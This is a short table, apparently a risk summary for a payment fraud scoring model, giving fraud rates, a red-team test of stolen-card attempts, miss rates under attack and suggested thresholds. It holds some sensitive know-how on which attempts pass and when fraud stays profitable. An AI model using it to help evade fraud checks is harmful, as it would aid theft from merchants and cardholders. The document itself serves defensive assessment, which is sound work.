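| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main claim | About 2% of payments with this score are fraudulent in ordinary traffic. A gang using 400 stolen cards a week could raise this to about 5%. |
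| Population | One week of traffic: 10,000 payments and 200 frauds, after 60 days of disputes (95% interval for the fraud rate: 1.7% to 2.3%) |
| Actor's choices | Amount, delivery address, device and time of purchase |
| Actor's knowledge of the model | Whether a payment passes, but not its score |
| Hidden information | Which cards are stolen |
| Attempts and cost | 400 cards a week, one attempt per card, $10 per card |
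| Test | Two testers, five days, 200 attempts, of which 150 passed (95% interval: 69% to 81%, for these testers only) |
| Band error rate | 4.9% with 400 cards. The merchant breaks even at about 256 cards. |
| Miss rate | 40% in ordinary traffic and 56% during the attack, at a threshold that blocks 1% of honest payments |
| Worst part of the band, for selection on visible features | 15.5% for a tenth of the band and 8% for a fifth. Any part larger than 45% stays profitable. |
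| Repeated attempts | 98% chance that at least one of three independent attempts passes; about $13 in cards per successful fraud |
| Suggested threshold | 2.4% to minimize regret, or 0.9% to avoid a loss even during the attack |
| Not covered | Gangs with more cards, thieves who control the cardholder's own phone, and anyone who can see scores |
| Valid until | Three months from the test, any change to the model, or 12 frauds in one week's 300 random checks, whichever comes first |
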